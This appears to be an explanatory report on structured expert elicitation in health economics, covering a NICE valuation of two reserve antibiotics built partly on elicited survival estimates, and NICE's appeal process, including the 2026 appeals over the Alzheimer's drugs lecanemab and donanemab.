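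Honest experts make predictable mistakes too. A doctor may give too much weight to a memorable recovery (availability bias) or stay too close to the first number mentioned (anchoring). Someone who hopes a treatment works will recall the supporting evidence more easily. The most common result is overconfidence. When people give ranges that should contain the true value 80% of the time, fewer than half of those ranges may contain it.

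Telling experts not to be overconfident does very little. Asking separately for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and the middle works better, because each question makes the expert think about different possibilities. Asking for the two extremes first may also stop the expert from anchoring on the middle value. Practice questions with feedback help too. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, tend to be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In one study of petroleum engineering students, training that explained the biases and gave strategies against them reduced overconfidence but not anchoring.

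Training also has to teach experts to distinguish uncertainty about an average from variation between patients. Perhaps 5% of frail patients and 60% of fit ones survive for ten years. An oncologist might give 5% to 60% as the range, but the model requires a range for the average across all patients, which the oncologist could be fairly sure is between 15% and 25%.

The organisers try out the questions on a few people before the real exercise. All 16 guidelines that the project reviewed agreed that a pilot is needed, and such agreement was unusual.

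### Drawing out a distribution

Each expert answers alone, even if a group discussion follows. In a group, a confident or senior person can sway the others, and the pressure to agree can hide disagreements. Good facilitators can limit this, but health agencies have few of them. Answering alone also leaves a record of what each person thought.

The expert begins with the lowest and highest plausible values. Two methods are then available for filling in the shape between them.

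An oncologist might use the bisection method to estimate the share of patients who will be alive ten years after starting the invented drug. The oncologist first names a value that the true share is equally likely to be above or below, say 20%. The oncologist then splits the range below 20% into two equally likely parts, at 17%, and does the same for the range above, at 23%. These three quartiles imply a 25% chance that the true share is below 17%, a 50% chance that it is between 17% and 23%, and a 25% chance that it is above 23%.

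With chips and bins, the organisers divide the range into intervals and give the oncologist a fixed number of chips, perhaps 20, so that each chip stands for a 5% probability. The same beliefs might look like this:

| Share alive at ten years | Chips | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | 3 | 15% |
| 15–20% | 7 | 35% |
| 20–25% | 7 | 35% |
| 25–30% | 3 | 15% |

The expert sees the result as a graph and can change it. The organisers also record the expert's reasons, which may show that the expert misunderstood the question or was thinking of an unusual group of patients.

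An analyst then fits a smooth curve to the answers, because the economic model samples from a full distribution. For a share between 0 and 1, the analyst usually chooses the beta distribution that comes closest to the expert's points. The best fit here is roughly a beta distribution with parameters 12.6 and 50.4, which has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

The two parameters add up to 63, so the oncologist is claiming to know about as much as someone who had followed 63 similar patients for ten years and seen about 13 survive. If the oncologist has treated only eight such patients and knows of no other evidence, the curve is too narrow.

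### Combining three experts

Suppose three oncologists' answers give distributions with means of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30, and standard deviations of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The protocol combines them in a linear pool with equal weights, which is equivalent to picking one of the three oncologists at random and drawing a value from that person's distribution.

The pool's mean is the average of the three means:

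(0.20 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.30

Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts. One is the average of the experts' own variances, which reflects how unsure each of them is:

(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05²) / 3 = 0.0050

The other is the spread of their means around 0.30, which reflects how much they disagree:

(0.10² + 0.10² + 0²) / 3 ≈ 0.0067

Together these give a variance of about 0.0117, or a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is larger than any single expert's. If all three experts had agreed on a mean of 0.30, the standard deviation would have been 0.07, so more than half of the variance comes from disagreement between the experts about the mean.

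Other formulas give very different answers. A logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' distributions together instead of adding them, and so favours values that everyone finds plausible. If the three distributions are bell-shaped, the pooled distribution has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of about 0.06. An analyst could instead treat the experts as three separate studies and combine them by standard meta-analysis, which gives the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.03. That calculation assumes each expert relies on evidence none of the others has seen. Oncologists read the same journals, so this standard deviation would be far too small.

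The choice of pool can affect a decision. Suppose the drug is good value only if more than 40% of patients survive for ten years. The chance of this is about 17% in the linear pool, almost all of it from the second oncologist, and about 1% in the logarithmic pool. A committee given the 17% figure might look for more data, while one given the 1% figure would probably refuse the drug.

No formula for combining judgements has every desirable property, but Bojke and colleagues prefer the linear pool because it keeps the experts' disagreement visible and can show that more research is worthwhile. They also report a simulation study in which it performed worst of the methods tested, though they doubt that the result applies generally.

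The average from a linear pool may be a value that hardly anyone believes. The midpoints of the four asthma ranges average about 62%, which is outside three of the four doctors' ranges. The mean is then of little use by itself, and the organisers need to find out why the answers differ. Perhaps the doctors see different patients. Bojke and colleagues accept that combining the answers may sometimes be wrong.

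The final report should justify each choice of method and give the number of experts who declined to take part. Analysts may adjust answers to make them consistent with each other, but not to make the experts seem to agree.

The asthma exercise took seven months and about five months of full-time work, even with only four doctors and no pooling. A company has 56 days for its NICE submission, so it would have to start such an exercise long before the invitation arrives.

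### What the project tested

These methods are hard to test because nobody can directly observe what an expert knows. If a doctor's estimate is wrong, the doctor may have had poor information or may have expressed good information badly. Bojke and colleagues got around this with a computer game in which they controlled everything the players knew.

The players were 72 students at the University of York, most of them in clinical training. They acted as doctors, choosing between two invented pills and seeing how many patients recovered on each clinic day. Afterwards they gave a probability distribution for the share of all patients who would recover on the better pill. The researchers knew what each student had seen, so they could calculate the distribution that this evidence justified and compare it with the student's answer. More accurate answers earned more money, with an average payment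 of about £31.

The first experiment compared bisection with chips and bins. The two methods were similarly accurate overall, and neither made students guess systematically too high or too low. However, bisection produced wider distributions when the evidence was strong. About 65% of the students preferred chips and bins, and 32% preferred bisection.

The more worrying result was that the students were overconfident when the evidence was poor, which is when experts are most useful. Their distributions were only a little more than half as wide as they should have been when they had seen ten days of erratic results, but typically about four times as wide as the evidence justified when they had seen 25 days of consistent results. They hardly adjusted to the quality of the evidence, even though they had received training.

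In the second experiment, students saw a mixture of two kinds of patient and had to estimate the result for a different mixture. This made them no less accurate. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021), the same team's journal article, concludes from this that such extrapolation is unlikely to make judgements worse. The full report cautions that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The task was also fairly easy, since the students had seen both kinds of patient and only had to reweight them. A doctor predicting the effects of a new type of drug has a much harder job.

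In the third experiment, students gave their own answers and then saw an invented summary of a group's answers. Only 20% changed their answers when the group agreed with them. When the group disagreed, 54% changed their answers if it was about as certain as they were, and 61% if it was more certain. It is reasonable to respond more to disagreement, but the students who changed their answers had initially been no less accurate than those who did not. A group can therefore move towards agreement without most of the changes coming from its worst-informed members.

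Students playing a game for two hours are a poor substitute for doctors with decades of experience, and the researchers admit that real experts also learn from colleagues and published studies. Still, most parts of the protocol have less evidence behind them than this. Bojke and colleagues say that almost none of the choices in an elicitation exercise has good empirical support, in health or elsewhere. Where evidence was missing, they relied on nine principles, such as transparency, suitability for people without statistical training, and respect for differences between experts.

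Much of the protocol is therefore a reasoned convention, rather like NICE's 3.5% discount rate, and both keep results comparable.

### Five protocols compared

Soares and colleagues wrote their report for a task force of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. They compare the MRC protocol with four others that researchers have used in health:

| Protocol | Interaction between experts | Weighting | How the answers are combined |
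|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield (SHELF) | Each answers alone, then a facilitator leads a discussion | None | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke's classical method | None required | By score on questions with known answers | Weighted average |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Each answers alone, discusses, then answers alone again | Equal or by score | Average of the second answers |
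| Modified Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Equal | Average after a fixed number of rounds |
| Medical Research Council | None required, but discussion may follow | Equal unless organisers justify otherwise | Linear pool |

Methods for combining expert judgements differ mainly in whether they seek agreement or average the answers. The Sheffield method seeks agreement, and experts who cannot agree consider what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. In one study that used it, doctors saw early survival curves for a cell therapy for myeloma, a blood cancer, and estimated how the curves would continue. They first answered alone, then agreed on joint estimates.

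Discussion lets experts share information and discover that they interpreted a question differently. Three of the four asthma doctors said they would have liked some discussion. But it can produce a distribution that is too narrow, because a person who gives way in the meeting may still have doubts. Soares and colleagues therefore think that consensus methods suit rare diseases and new technologies, where each expert knows only a little, and are less suitable for deciding whether to pay for more research. For that decision, the decision-maker also needs to know how much the experts disagree.

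The MRC protocol is the only one of the five designed specifically for health decisions, and Soares and colleagues suggest using it when time is short. It allows a consensus stage. The protocol's full report says the experts will usually interact remotely, through rounds of anonymous feedback, but the journal article on it recommends that they meet face to face.

Few agencies have adopted any such method. Soares and colleagues name NICE, the Canadian agency CADTH (now Canada's Drug Agency) and the Dutch Zorginstituut Nederland as advocates of structured elicitation. Most published health studies follow none of the five protocols exactly. Soares and colleagues would rather each agency chose a method that suits its own decisions and used it consistently than have every agency follow the same protocol.

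### How accurate the experts are

A well-run exercise can still collect wrong answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the classical method to check for this. Experts answer the questions of interest and at least ten "seed" questions on the same subject. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

The score has two parts. The first, statistical accuracy, measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as it should. An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten questions should capture about nine of the answers. If the ranges were as reliable as the expert said, the chance of capturing four or fewer would be about 1 in 7,000, so an expert who does that badly gets almost no weight. The second, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could score well with ranges that capture the truth at the right rate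 but are too wide to be useful.

Suppose the three oncologists earn weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The pooled estimate of ten-year survival falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.09, because the second oncologist, who was the most optimistic, now has little weight.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, looked at 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. These were professional studies with specialists, so strong credentials do not guarantee good probabilities.

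Weighting by score seems to help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that it did better than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours weighting. In a fairer test, which set the weights on some of the questions and checked them on the rest, weighting did better in 26 of the 33, according to Bojke and colleagues. That is still a strong result, though it comes from the method's inventor and a colleague who also worked on the MRC protocol.

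The MRC protocol uses equal weights mainly because good seed questions are hard to find in health. They have to be close to the real question, yet the experts must not already know the answers. A study of antibiotic resistance did this by asking about ten resistance rates from earlier years before asking about future ones. For a new gene therapy there may be no comparable past figures, and it may be impossible to find questions that are fair to everyone on a panel that includes surgeons, geneticists and nurses. The health studies that had tried weighting used four seed questions or fewer, well short of the recommended ten.

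Bojke and colleagues reject critics' argument that even ten questions are far too few. They say the scores only have to separate better experts from worse ones, and that in simulations ten questions were enough to tell a well-calibrated expert from a slightly overconfident one. Soares and colleagues worry that a well-informed expert with a stake in the drug could score highly on neutral seed questions and then have extra influence on the one question where the stake matters.

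Nearly all of this evidence concerns the seed questions. Researchers turned to experts for the quantity they wanted because nobody could measure it, so they rarely find out its true value.

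## Two antibiotics valued partly on elicited judgements

In 2021 the NHS wanted to know what two new antibiotics were worth, but nobody had measured one of the quantities it needed. Academics from York and Sheffield elicited judgements of that quantity using the Medical Research Council (MRC) protocol. Laura Bojke, who led the work on that protocol, helped to design and run the exercise, so inexperience can't explain its problems.

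The two drugs are cefiderocol, made by Shionogi, and ceftazidime–avibactam, made by Pfizer. Both treat severe infections that resist other antibiotics. Doctors hold such drugs in reserve because bacteria develop resistance as use increases. A company paid per dose therefore earns little from them. According to NICE's *Cefiderocol for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* (2022), companies had only 41 new antimicrobials in clinical trials in 2020, compared with about 1,800 immune-based cancer drugs.

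NHS England therefore offered to pay a fixed subscription, however much of the drug hospitals used. To help set the payment, NICE had to estimate the total net health benefit to patients in England over 20 years. The evaluators set the drug's price to zero and converted every £20,000 of other NHS costs or savings into one QALY. Any error in the QALYs could affect the payment, whereas in an ordinary appraisal an error matters only if it moves the drug across the threshold.

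### Why the trials did not help

Three randomised trials had compared cefiderocol with other treatments. Two enrolled only patients whose infections still responded to carbapenems, an older class of antibiotics. The third included carbapenem-resistant infections, but very few involved metallo-beta-lactamases (MBLs), the enzymes that made bacteria resistant in the evaluators' model. A drug whose main advantage is working when others fail will look no better than those others in patients whom they can still treat. Three observational studies covered MBL infections, but they were small and had no comparison group.

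A better trial would be difficult to run. In *Assessing the Value of New Antimicrobials*, Woods, Kearns and Schmitt (2025) doubt that anyone would consider it ethical to randomise patients whose infections resist every drug except the new one.

The evaluators turned to laboratory tests instead. In these tests, technicians grow bacteria from a patient in rising concentrations of an antibiotic. If a concentration below a set "breakpoint" stops the growth, the bacteria count as susceptible. The evaluators combined such studies and estimated that 67% of MBL-producing Enterobacterales, a common group of bacteria, are susceptible to cefiderocol, with a 95% interval of 22% to 95%. When they used a different organisation's breakpoints, the estimate rose to between 87% and 98%.

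They still had to link laboratory results to patient survival. Some studies had done this for patients who started treatment before their test results arrived, but none had done it for patients whose doctors chose a drug after seeing the results.

### What the experts estimated

Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Final report for the technology evaluation of cefiderocol*, asked experts about three infections: pneumonia caught in hospital, pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and complicated urinary tract infections. For each, the experts estimated the share of patients alive 30 days after starting treatment, the average hospital stay, and how much of that stay patients would spend on each type of ward. They answered first for patients whose bacteria were susceptible to the drug they received, and then for the same patients if no antibiotic worked and doctors could only try a combination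 of drugs as a last resort. The same exercise informed the evaluations of both antibiotics.

Each expert worked alone in a web application, using the chips and bins method. The team then combined the answers in a linear pool with equal weights. It wanted about ten experts. Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) report in *Cefiderocol for treating severe aerobic Gram-negative bacterial infections* that 11 agreed to take part, nine started and seven finished. For two of the three infections, two experts rated patients as more likely to survive if the drug did not work. The team judged this implausible and removed both experts from the main analysis, leaving five. NICE gives the number of experts as five to seven, depending on the question, probably because the two who stopped early had answered some questions.

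| Patients | Alive after 30 days | 95% interval | With the two removed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, drug works | 85% | 64–98% | 75% |
| Urinary infection, no drug works | 61% | 23–92% | 55% |
| Pneumonia, drug works | 58% | 23–89% | 56% |
| Pneumonia, no drug works | 38% | 9–73% | 44% |

(The pneumonia rows combine the two kinds of pneumonia. The last column applies the evaluators' weights to their published results for all experts.)

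The intervals are very wide. For pneumonia patients on a working drug, the evaluators fitted a beta distribution with parameters of 3.99 and 2.91. These add up to about seven, so the panel as a whole expressed about as much certainty as following seven such patients would give.

Removing the two experts increased the estimated gain in pneumonia survival from a working drug from about 12.5 percentage points to the 20 used in the main analysis. Woods and colleagues point out that the infections and outcomes stay in the same order either way, but the model uses the size of the gain as well as its direction. The two experts may well have misread the question, since a working antibiotic should not make patients more likely to die. If so, others may have misread it in less obvious ways. The team did at least publish the results both with and without the two experts.

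The exercise also had weaknesses that the protocol warns about. The team found its experts through recommendations from colleagues and tested the questions on one senior doctor. It sent the group's results to the experts so they could reconsider, but only two said they had looked at the results, and one changed an answer.

The evaluators checked the experts' estimates of hospital stay against other data. The experts had estimated about 20 days if the drug worked and 24 if it did not. In one British study, patients with similar infections stayed for 47 days on average, counted from admission. The evaluators subtracted the time before targeted treatment began and got 25 to 34 days. They called the experts' estimates comparable, although both are below that range. They report no such check for survival.

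For another input, the evaluators had both data and expert opinion. The model needed an estimate of how often patients with a strongly suspected MBL infection really have one. Laboratory records suggested about 15%, but the nine specialists who gave usable answers to the evaluators' survey put it at 71% on average. Neither figure is clearly right, because some of the laboratory tests may have been ordered on a much weaker suspicion. The evaluators used the records in their main analysis and the survey as an alternative.

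### From survival to QALYs

The elicited survival gain turned out to apply to few patients. Take 1,000 people with a confirmed MBL Enterobacterales infection. In the model, about 910 of them can take an existing drug that is relatively safe for the kidneys. Another 70 can take only a more toxic one, and 20 have no existing option. If cefiderocol works for 67% of those 20, it helps about 13 people, and a 20-point gain in survival means that roughly three more are alive after 30 days. (This rough sum assumes that bacteria resistant to everything else are no more likely to resist cefiderocol.)

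Most of the estimated benefit came from avoiding the kidney damage that the older drugs can cause, and the evaluators could draw on published studies of that damage. The elicited figures still mattered because they set the baseline risk of death, to which the model added deaths from kidney damage.

The gains per patient were small, partly because people who get these infections tend to be old and already ill. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 QALYs for cefiderocol (about one to eight weeks of full health) and from 0.08 to 0.16 for ceftazidime–avibactam. *Ceftazidime with avibactam for treating severe aerobic Gram-negative bacterial infections* (Harnan, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) contains the full evaluation of the second drug.

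To get a national total, the evaluators multiplied these gains by the number of patients, which was also uncertain. Laboratory records do not include the site of infection, so analysts had to guess it from the type of sample. One method gave 600 eligible cefiderocol patients a year, and another gave 1,300. Across the main scenarios, the 20-year benefit ranged from 896 to 3,559 QALYs for cefiderocol and from 531 to 2,342 for ceftazidime–avibactam.

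### How the committee tripled the estimate

NICE set up a special committee for the two drugs. For cefiderocol, it went from the evaluators' results to its own conclusion like this:

| Step | QALYs |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' main scenarios, over 20 years | 896–3,559 |
| Committee's preferred assumptions | about 5,400 |
| Doubled, because more patients would benefit | about 10,800 |
| Raised by half, for benefits missing from the model | about 16,200 |
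| At least 60% assigned to a ten-year contract | at least 970 a year |

For ceftazidime–avibactam, the committee's preferred assumptions gave 3,700 QALYs, which it raised to 8,800.

The committee accepted the elicited link between laboratory results and survival. People who commented on the evaluators' report had objected that there were too few experts, and that a laboratory test cannot show how well a drug reaches the site of infection. The clinical experts at the meeting agreed that many other things affect survival, but thought the approach reasonable because there was nothing better. The committee took the same view and recorded that the link added uncertainty.

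Other numbers went into the model with much less scrutiny. European data implied that resistance to cefiderocol would rise by less than 0.2% over 20 years. The evaluators thought this was too low and tried 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%. An infectious disease specialist on the committee said 5% was the most likely, and the committee adopted it. The committee also had to estimate how many patients could not take the older, toxic drugs. A member said "close to 40%" for one drug, and a clinical expert said 5% to 10% for another class. The committee settled on 20% overall.

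One member also supplied every number for a scenario in which a new, highly resistant infection appears. The member gave this a 1% chance, with 25 patients in the first year and growth of 20% a year. The committee found the scenario highly uncertain and not entirely relevant. It still concluded that the model undervalued cefiderocol by assuming that resistance to competing drugs would not increase.

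In ordinary appraisals, clinical experts leave before the committee decides. Here six of the 18 committee members were infectious disease specialists, so someone who gave an estimate could also help decide whether to accept it.

The two multipliers had the least support. The clinical experts did not know whether flaws in the laboratory records made the patient count too high or too low. The committee nevertheless decided the true number was at least double the count, because the evaluators had left out other bacteria and groups such as transplant patients. The extra 50% covered further benefits, such as allowing operations to go ahead and insuring the NHS against a future outbreak. NICE shows no calculation behind the 50%, and the committee admitted it had no basis for deciding how much extra the NHS would pay for the insurance. Two-thirds of the final 16,200 QALYs come from these two multipliers,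 and NICE gives no range for either.

At £20,000 per QALY, 970 QALYs are worth £19.4 million a year. NICE does not state in its guidance how much the NHS agreed to pay, and the two sides negotiated the sum, so it may be quite different from that figure. The contracts began in July 2022. Shionogi receives quarterly payments for three years, with an option to extend the contract to ten years.

### What the evaluators and others thought

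Woods and colleagues later criticised the committee's increases as subjective. They say the model already included several of the benefits on the committee's list, which suggests the committee counted some of them twice. They also argue that such an adjustment does not show companies what the NHS values or what evidence it wants.

The committee's worry was reasonable, because leaving out a benefit that nobody can measure amounts to valuing it at zero. But it could have set its multipliers the way the evaluators estimated survival, by asking each member privately for a range and publishing the answers. The evaluators used the most careful procedure for numbers that affected few patients, while the committee chose the multipliers, which tripled the result, much less formally.

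Some outsiders shared the committee's view that the model missed part of the drugs' value. *Recent advances in addressing the market failure of new antimicrobials*, published in 2023, attributes this to the difficulty of the modelling and the lack of data. *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England* reports a survey of 235 senior doctors, 31% of those invited. About 70% welcomed the payment scheme, and they rated the two drugs above established treatments for their insurance value and for adding variety to the available drugs. However, they disagreed that the scheme would reduce carbapenem use, a reduction the clinical experts had given the committee as a reason to value cefiderocol more highly. Specialist pharmacists also supported the scheme in a later survey, *Exploring the perspectives of antimicrobial stewardship pharmacists in England*. Neither survey measured how much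 health the drugs produce.

By late 2024, NICE and NHS England had launched a new version of the scheme that keeps subscription-style contracts but replaces the QALY model with points for meeting clinical criteria. Woods and colleagues attribute the change to the cost of full evaluations and the uncertainty of their results. They object that many of the points are for novelty and unmet need, which are not the same as better health. Someone also still has to judge how much better a new drug is than the old ones, so the uncertainty remains even though the score does not show it.

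Woods and colleagues would prefer a simple, public model that NICE could reuse for many antibiotics. Experts would look at the evidence and estimate the model's main inputs, in discussion or through structured elicitation.

### How often structured elicitation is used

Structured elicitation is still uncommon at NICE, but its use is growing. Rupniewska, Mehboob and colleagues (2026) searched NICE's guidance documents for *Use and acceptability of structured expert elicitation in NICE technology appraisals* and found 29 evaluations that had used it, all but two from the past five years. NICE evaluates around 70 treatments a year, so these make up fewer than one in ten evaluations over that period. The search would have missed any exercise that a company described only in its own submission.

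The count also depends heavily on what "structured" means. Rupniewska and colleagues found only five cases among NICE's evaluations of highly specialised treatments, most of them for very rare diseases. Robert and Lakhanpal (2025), in *How Has Structured Expert Elicitation Been Used To Provide Evidence*, reviewed 27 submissions from the same programme and counted structured elicitation in all 27. But they describe the elicitation as a way to generate qualitative data, whereas the MRC protocol requires probability distributions.

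Assessors sometimes want elicitation when companies have not done it. Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, looked at 15 NICE evaluations whose documents mentioned expert elicitation. Five companies had used a structured method and five an unstructured one, such as interviews. The other five had used neither, and in those cases the external assessment group recommended elicitation to fill gaps in the evidence. One company said the disease was too rare for it to find enough experts.

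Poor reporting is common. In ten of the 29 cases they found, Rupniewska and colleagues could not tell how many experts had taken part, and in three they found no description of the method. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, a systematic review from 2025, found that companies often consult experts about survival but seldom use structured methods. The companies that do use them run and report the exercise in such different ways that it is hard to know how far to trust the answers.

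Committees discussed the elicitation in only eight of the 29 cases. They accepted all or some of the results in six, which is encouraging, but there are too few cases to show much. In one of the other two, the committee doubted the methods and the results, and objected that the company had used them for only one of the treatments it was comparing. In the other, the committee preferred the external assessment group's survival curves to those the company said its experts supported.

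The work involved deters some companies. To reduce it, researchers have published STEER, a free set of question templates, training slides and software based on the MRC protocol. Four of the 29 evaluations used it. STEER saves time on design, but organisers still have to find experts who will take part. For a NICE appraisal in kidney cancer, a team using STEER planned to contact 40 specialists to recruit between five and ten.

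## Appeals and court challenges against NICE

NICE does not publish a committee's final draft guidance as final until the formal participants have had a chance to appeal. Their right to do so comes from regulation 9 of a set of government regulations, *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* (2013). A "person aggrieved" by a recommendation can appeal on any of three grounds:

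1. NICE failed to act fairly in the assessment that led to the recommendation.
2. NICE exceeded its powers.
3. The recommendation is unreasonable in the light of the evidence submitted to NICE.

Fairness here means fair procedure. Under NICE's current rules, set out in *Making an appeal*, a committee acts unfairly if it leaves out relevant data, but not if it considers the data and reaches a view the company dislikes. No one can appeal by arguing that refusing a drug is unfair to patients. The second ground covers unlawful acts, including breaches of equality law.

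NICE reads the third ground narrowly, as covering only guidance that is "obviously and unarguably wrong, illogical, or 'does not add up'". For the invented drug in earlier sections, the company assumed a lifelong benefit (1.6 QALYs) and the assessment group assumed one that fades (0.8 QALYs). If both assumptions are defensible, the committee can choose the second and refuse the drug, and the company has no ground for appeal even if many experts would have chosen the first. The company might have a ground if the committee accepted a lifelong benefit but still used 0.8 QALYs.

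The appeal panel therefore makes no judgement of its own about the drug and accepts no new evidence, not even a new analysis of old evidence. A company with new data has to ask NICE to review the guidance instead. NICE reasons that an appeal panel cannot repeat the committee's months of submissions, consultation and expert advice.

### How an appeal works

The regulations refer to any "person aggrieved", but NICE accepts appeals only from consultees, the organisations and experts with full rights in the appraisal. The consultees listed in NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) include the company, national patient and carer groups, professional bodies, the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and local NHS boards. One charity won an appeal over dinutuximab, a drug for the childhood cancer neuroblastoma. Makers of competing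 drugs usually take part only as "commentators", who can't appeal.

Consultees have 15 working days from receiving the final draft to appeal. Since June 2025, anyone who wants to challenge a favourable recommendation must also give notice of their intention within the first five. If nobody does, NICE can publish two weeks sooner. NICE did not change the time limit for challenging a refusal. NICE's *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* reports that six of the 11 organisations that responded to its consultation supported the change, but three of the four patient groups opposed it. The main worry was that five days is too short to decide whether to appeal.

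One of NICE's non-executive directors then screens each point. The director can reject a point that the appraisal documents contradict, that is too minor to cast doubt on the recommendation, or that NICE has already corrected. Before deciding, the director gives the appellant a provisional view with reasons, and the appellant has ten working days to reply. If the director rejects every point, there is no hearing, but NICE publishes both sides' letters.

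Appeal points that pass the initial screening go to a panel of five. According to NICE's *Who considers the appeal?*, four members are independent of NICE and the fifth is another of its non-executive directors. The panel must include a lay member and people from the health service and the life sciences industry, and no member can have worked on the guidance. The Secretary of State approves the pool NICE draws members from.

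NICE aims to hold the hearing within eight weeks of the appeal, usually online and open to the public. The appellant can bring up to five people, including a lawyer, and NICE and the committee can together do the same. The panel asks the questions, and neither side may question the other directly. The panel then decides each point in private and publishes its reasons.

If the panel upholds a point, it can send the guidance back to the committee or ask for changes to the text. The committee then decides again and may well reach the same answer. Consultees can appeal against the new version, but they can't raise a rejected point again if it concerns a part that hasn't changed.

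Appeals are fairly rare. Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals against 30 final drafts, or about 7%. Of those drafts, 23 did not recommend the treatment. NICE's count does not include the number of successful appeals.

### The appeals over lecanemab and donanemab

Eisai's lecanemab and Eli Lilly's donanemab are treatments for early Alzheimer's disease. In June 2025 NICE refused both for the third time. It said that the benefits in trials were small, that evidence of long-term effectiveness was lacking, and that approval could displace other essential treatments.

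Both companies appealed, and the same five-person panel heard the two cases on consecutive days in January 2026. The decisions are in NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) and *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026). The panel upheld two of the seven points it heard from Eisai and four of the seven from Lilly, and sent both drugs back to the committee.

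One successful point, which both companies raised, was about the cost of giving the drugs. Patients receive them by infusion, which the NHS had never provided for this disease, so everyone had to estimate the cost from other treatments. Lilly estimated £207 per infusion, based on simple chemotherapy, while NHS England estimated £432. Patients have donanemab every four weeks, so the difference is about £2,900 per patient per year.

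Eisai had also used chemotherapy costs. The committee thought Eisai's method vague, partly because the company had consulted only three people about the resources needed and their answers varied considerably. But NHS England had not explained its own figure either. At the second meeting the committee could not choose between the estimates and asked NHS England for more detail. The explanation arrived, with a workbook of cost codes, four working days before the third meeting, at which the committee accepted NHS England's figure.

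NICE's representatives defended this at the hearing, saying that the document only explained an existing estimate, that companies usually get the papers about five working days ahead, and that neither company had asked for a postponement. They also said lecanemab would have been too expensive on either estimate.

The panel still found the procedure unfair. The committee had been undecided before it received the document and decided afterwards, so the panel did not accept that the document was merely explanatory. Lilly later needed 58 hours of analysis to check the codes and reported several errors, including double counting of inflation. NICE's rules allow a panel to treat a company's failure to complain promptly as a sign that nothing was unfair. The panel noted that neither company had asked for more time, but said a decision this important required giving them more time anyway.

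The panel was less strict about the cost of a genetic test that patients need before treatment. Eisai used a Scottish figure of £41.10, while NHS England gave £250 without a breakdown. The panel dismissed Eisai's complaint because the test's cost had very little effect on the ICER and a committee does not have to investigate every discrepancy in depth.

The other point both companies won was about carers. The committee used EQ-5D questionnaire results from GERAS, a study of carers. Those results implied that a carer's utility falls from 0.80 when the patient has mild Alzheimer's to 0.76 when it is severe. That is a loss of 0.04 QALYs a year, or about two weeks of full health. About 38% of carers in the study reported perfect health when the disease was mild, and about 39% when it was severe.

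The companies said this was not believable, since people with severe disease may be incontinent, delusional or unable to hold a conversation. They preferred vignette studies, in which people put a value on written descriptions of a carer's life. Lilly said its vignettes, and the assessment group's adjusted version of them, showed a fall of about 30%.

The committee accepted that EQ-5D might understate the burden, so it multiplied the effect by 1.8 to allow for patients with more than one carer. But it would not switch to the vignettes, because it thought the companies had not justified departing from the standard method and the vignettes had flaws. Some included effects that the committee did not count as health, such as carers having less time to themselves.

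The panel called the committee's position illogical because research, experts and carers all indicated that EQ-5D was inadequate here, NICE's manual allowed other methods, and multiplying a poor estimate by 1.8 did not correct it. The panel upheld the point on the third ground, finding the committee's position unreasonable in light of the evidence.

This decision went further than NICE's narrow wording suggests. The committee had given reasons for its choice, and one of its members told the panel that stakeholders often feel a general questionnaire misses what matters in their disease. If that feeling were enough to justify departing from the reference case, appraisals would soon stop being comparable. The committee's own knowledge that the figures were too low seems to have persuaded the panel. The panel did not say which figures to use instead, so the committee still had to choose.

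Lilly won two further points on procedure. The assessment group had criticised Lilly's long-term data shortly before the third meeting, and Lilly said the chair had prevented it from answering. One of its doctors said she had raised her hand repeatedly, but NICE's representative was not aware that Lilly had asked to speak. The panel concluded that the chair had a duty to invite comments on factual errors and had not done so.

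Lilly had also submitted an analysis that included the cost of unpaid care. The panel found too little evidence that the committee had considered this analysis, which the committee had to do even if it then rejected the analysis.

The appeal points that failed show how much freedom a committee has. The companies complained that the committee had counted "false hope" among the drugs' possible harms. The panel thought this reasonable because stakeholders had raised the concern and it had not changed the ICER the committee would accept. Eisai also objected that the committee had assumed a different loss of benefit after treatment for lecanemab than for donanemab. The panel accepted that different trials and different reasons for stopping treatment could justify the difference.

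### What happened afterwards

On 31 March 2026 NICE opened a new consultation, giving the companies four weeks to respond to the cost document and the criticisms of Lilly's data. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer’s treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (2026) reported that the committee would meet on 10 June, but it met on 8 July.

NICE had not published the details of that meeting by the end of the month. However, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026) quoted a NICE spokesperson as saying that Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions and begun price talks with NHS England. Lilly had not yet accepted them. On 22 September, pharmaphorum's *UK needs 'clearer path for dementia diagnosis and treatment'* (2026) reported that neither drug was available for routine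 NHS use.

These price talks are a reason to correct an error even when doing so would not reverse a refusal. If a drug costs far too much under both estimates of the infusion cost, the committee will refuse it at its current price. But the company still needs to know how large a discount to offer, and every £100 the NHS spends on an infusion leaves £100 less for the drug.

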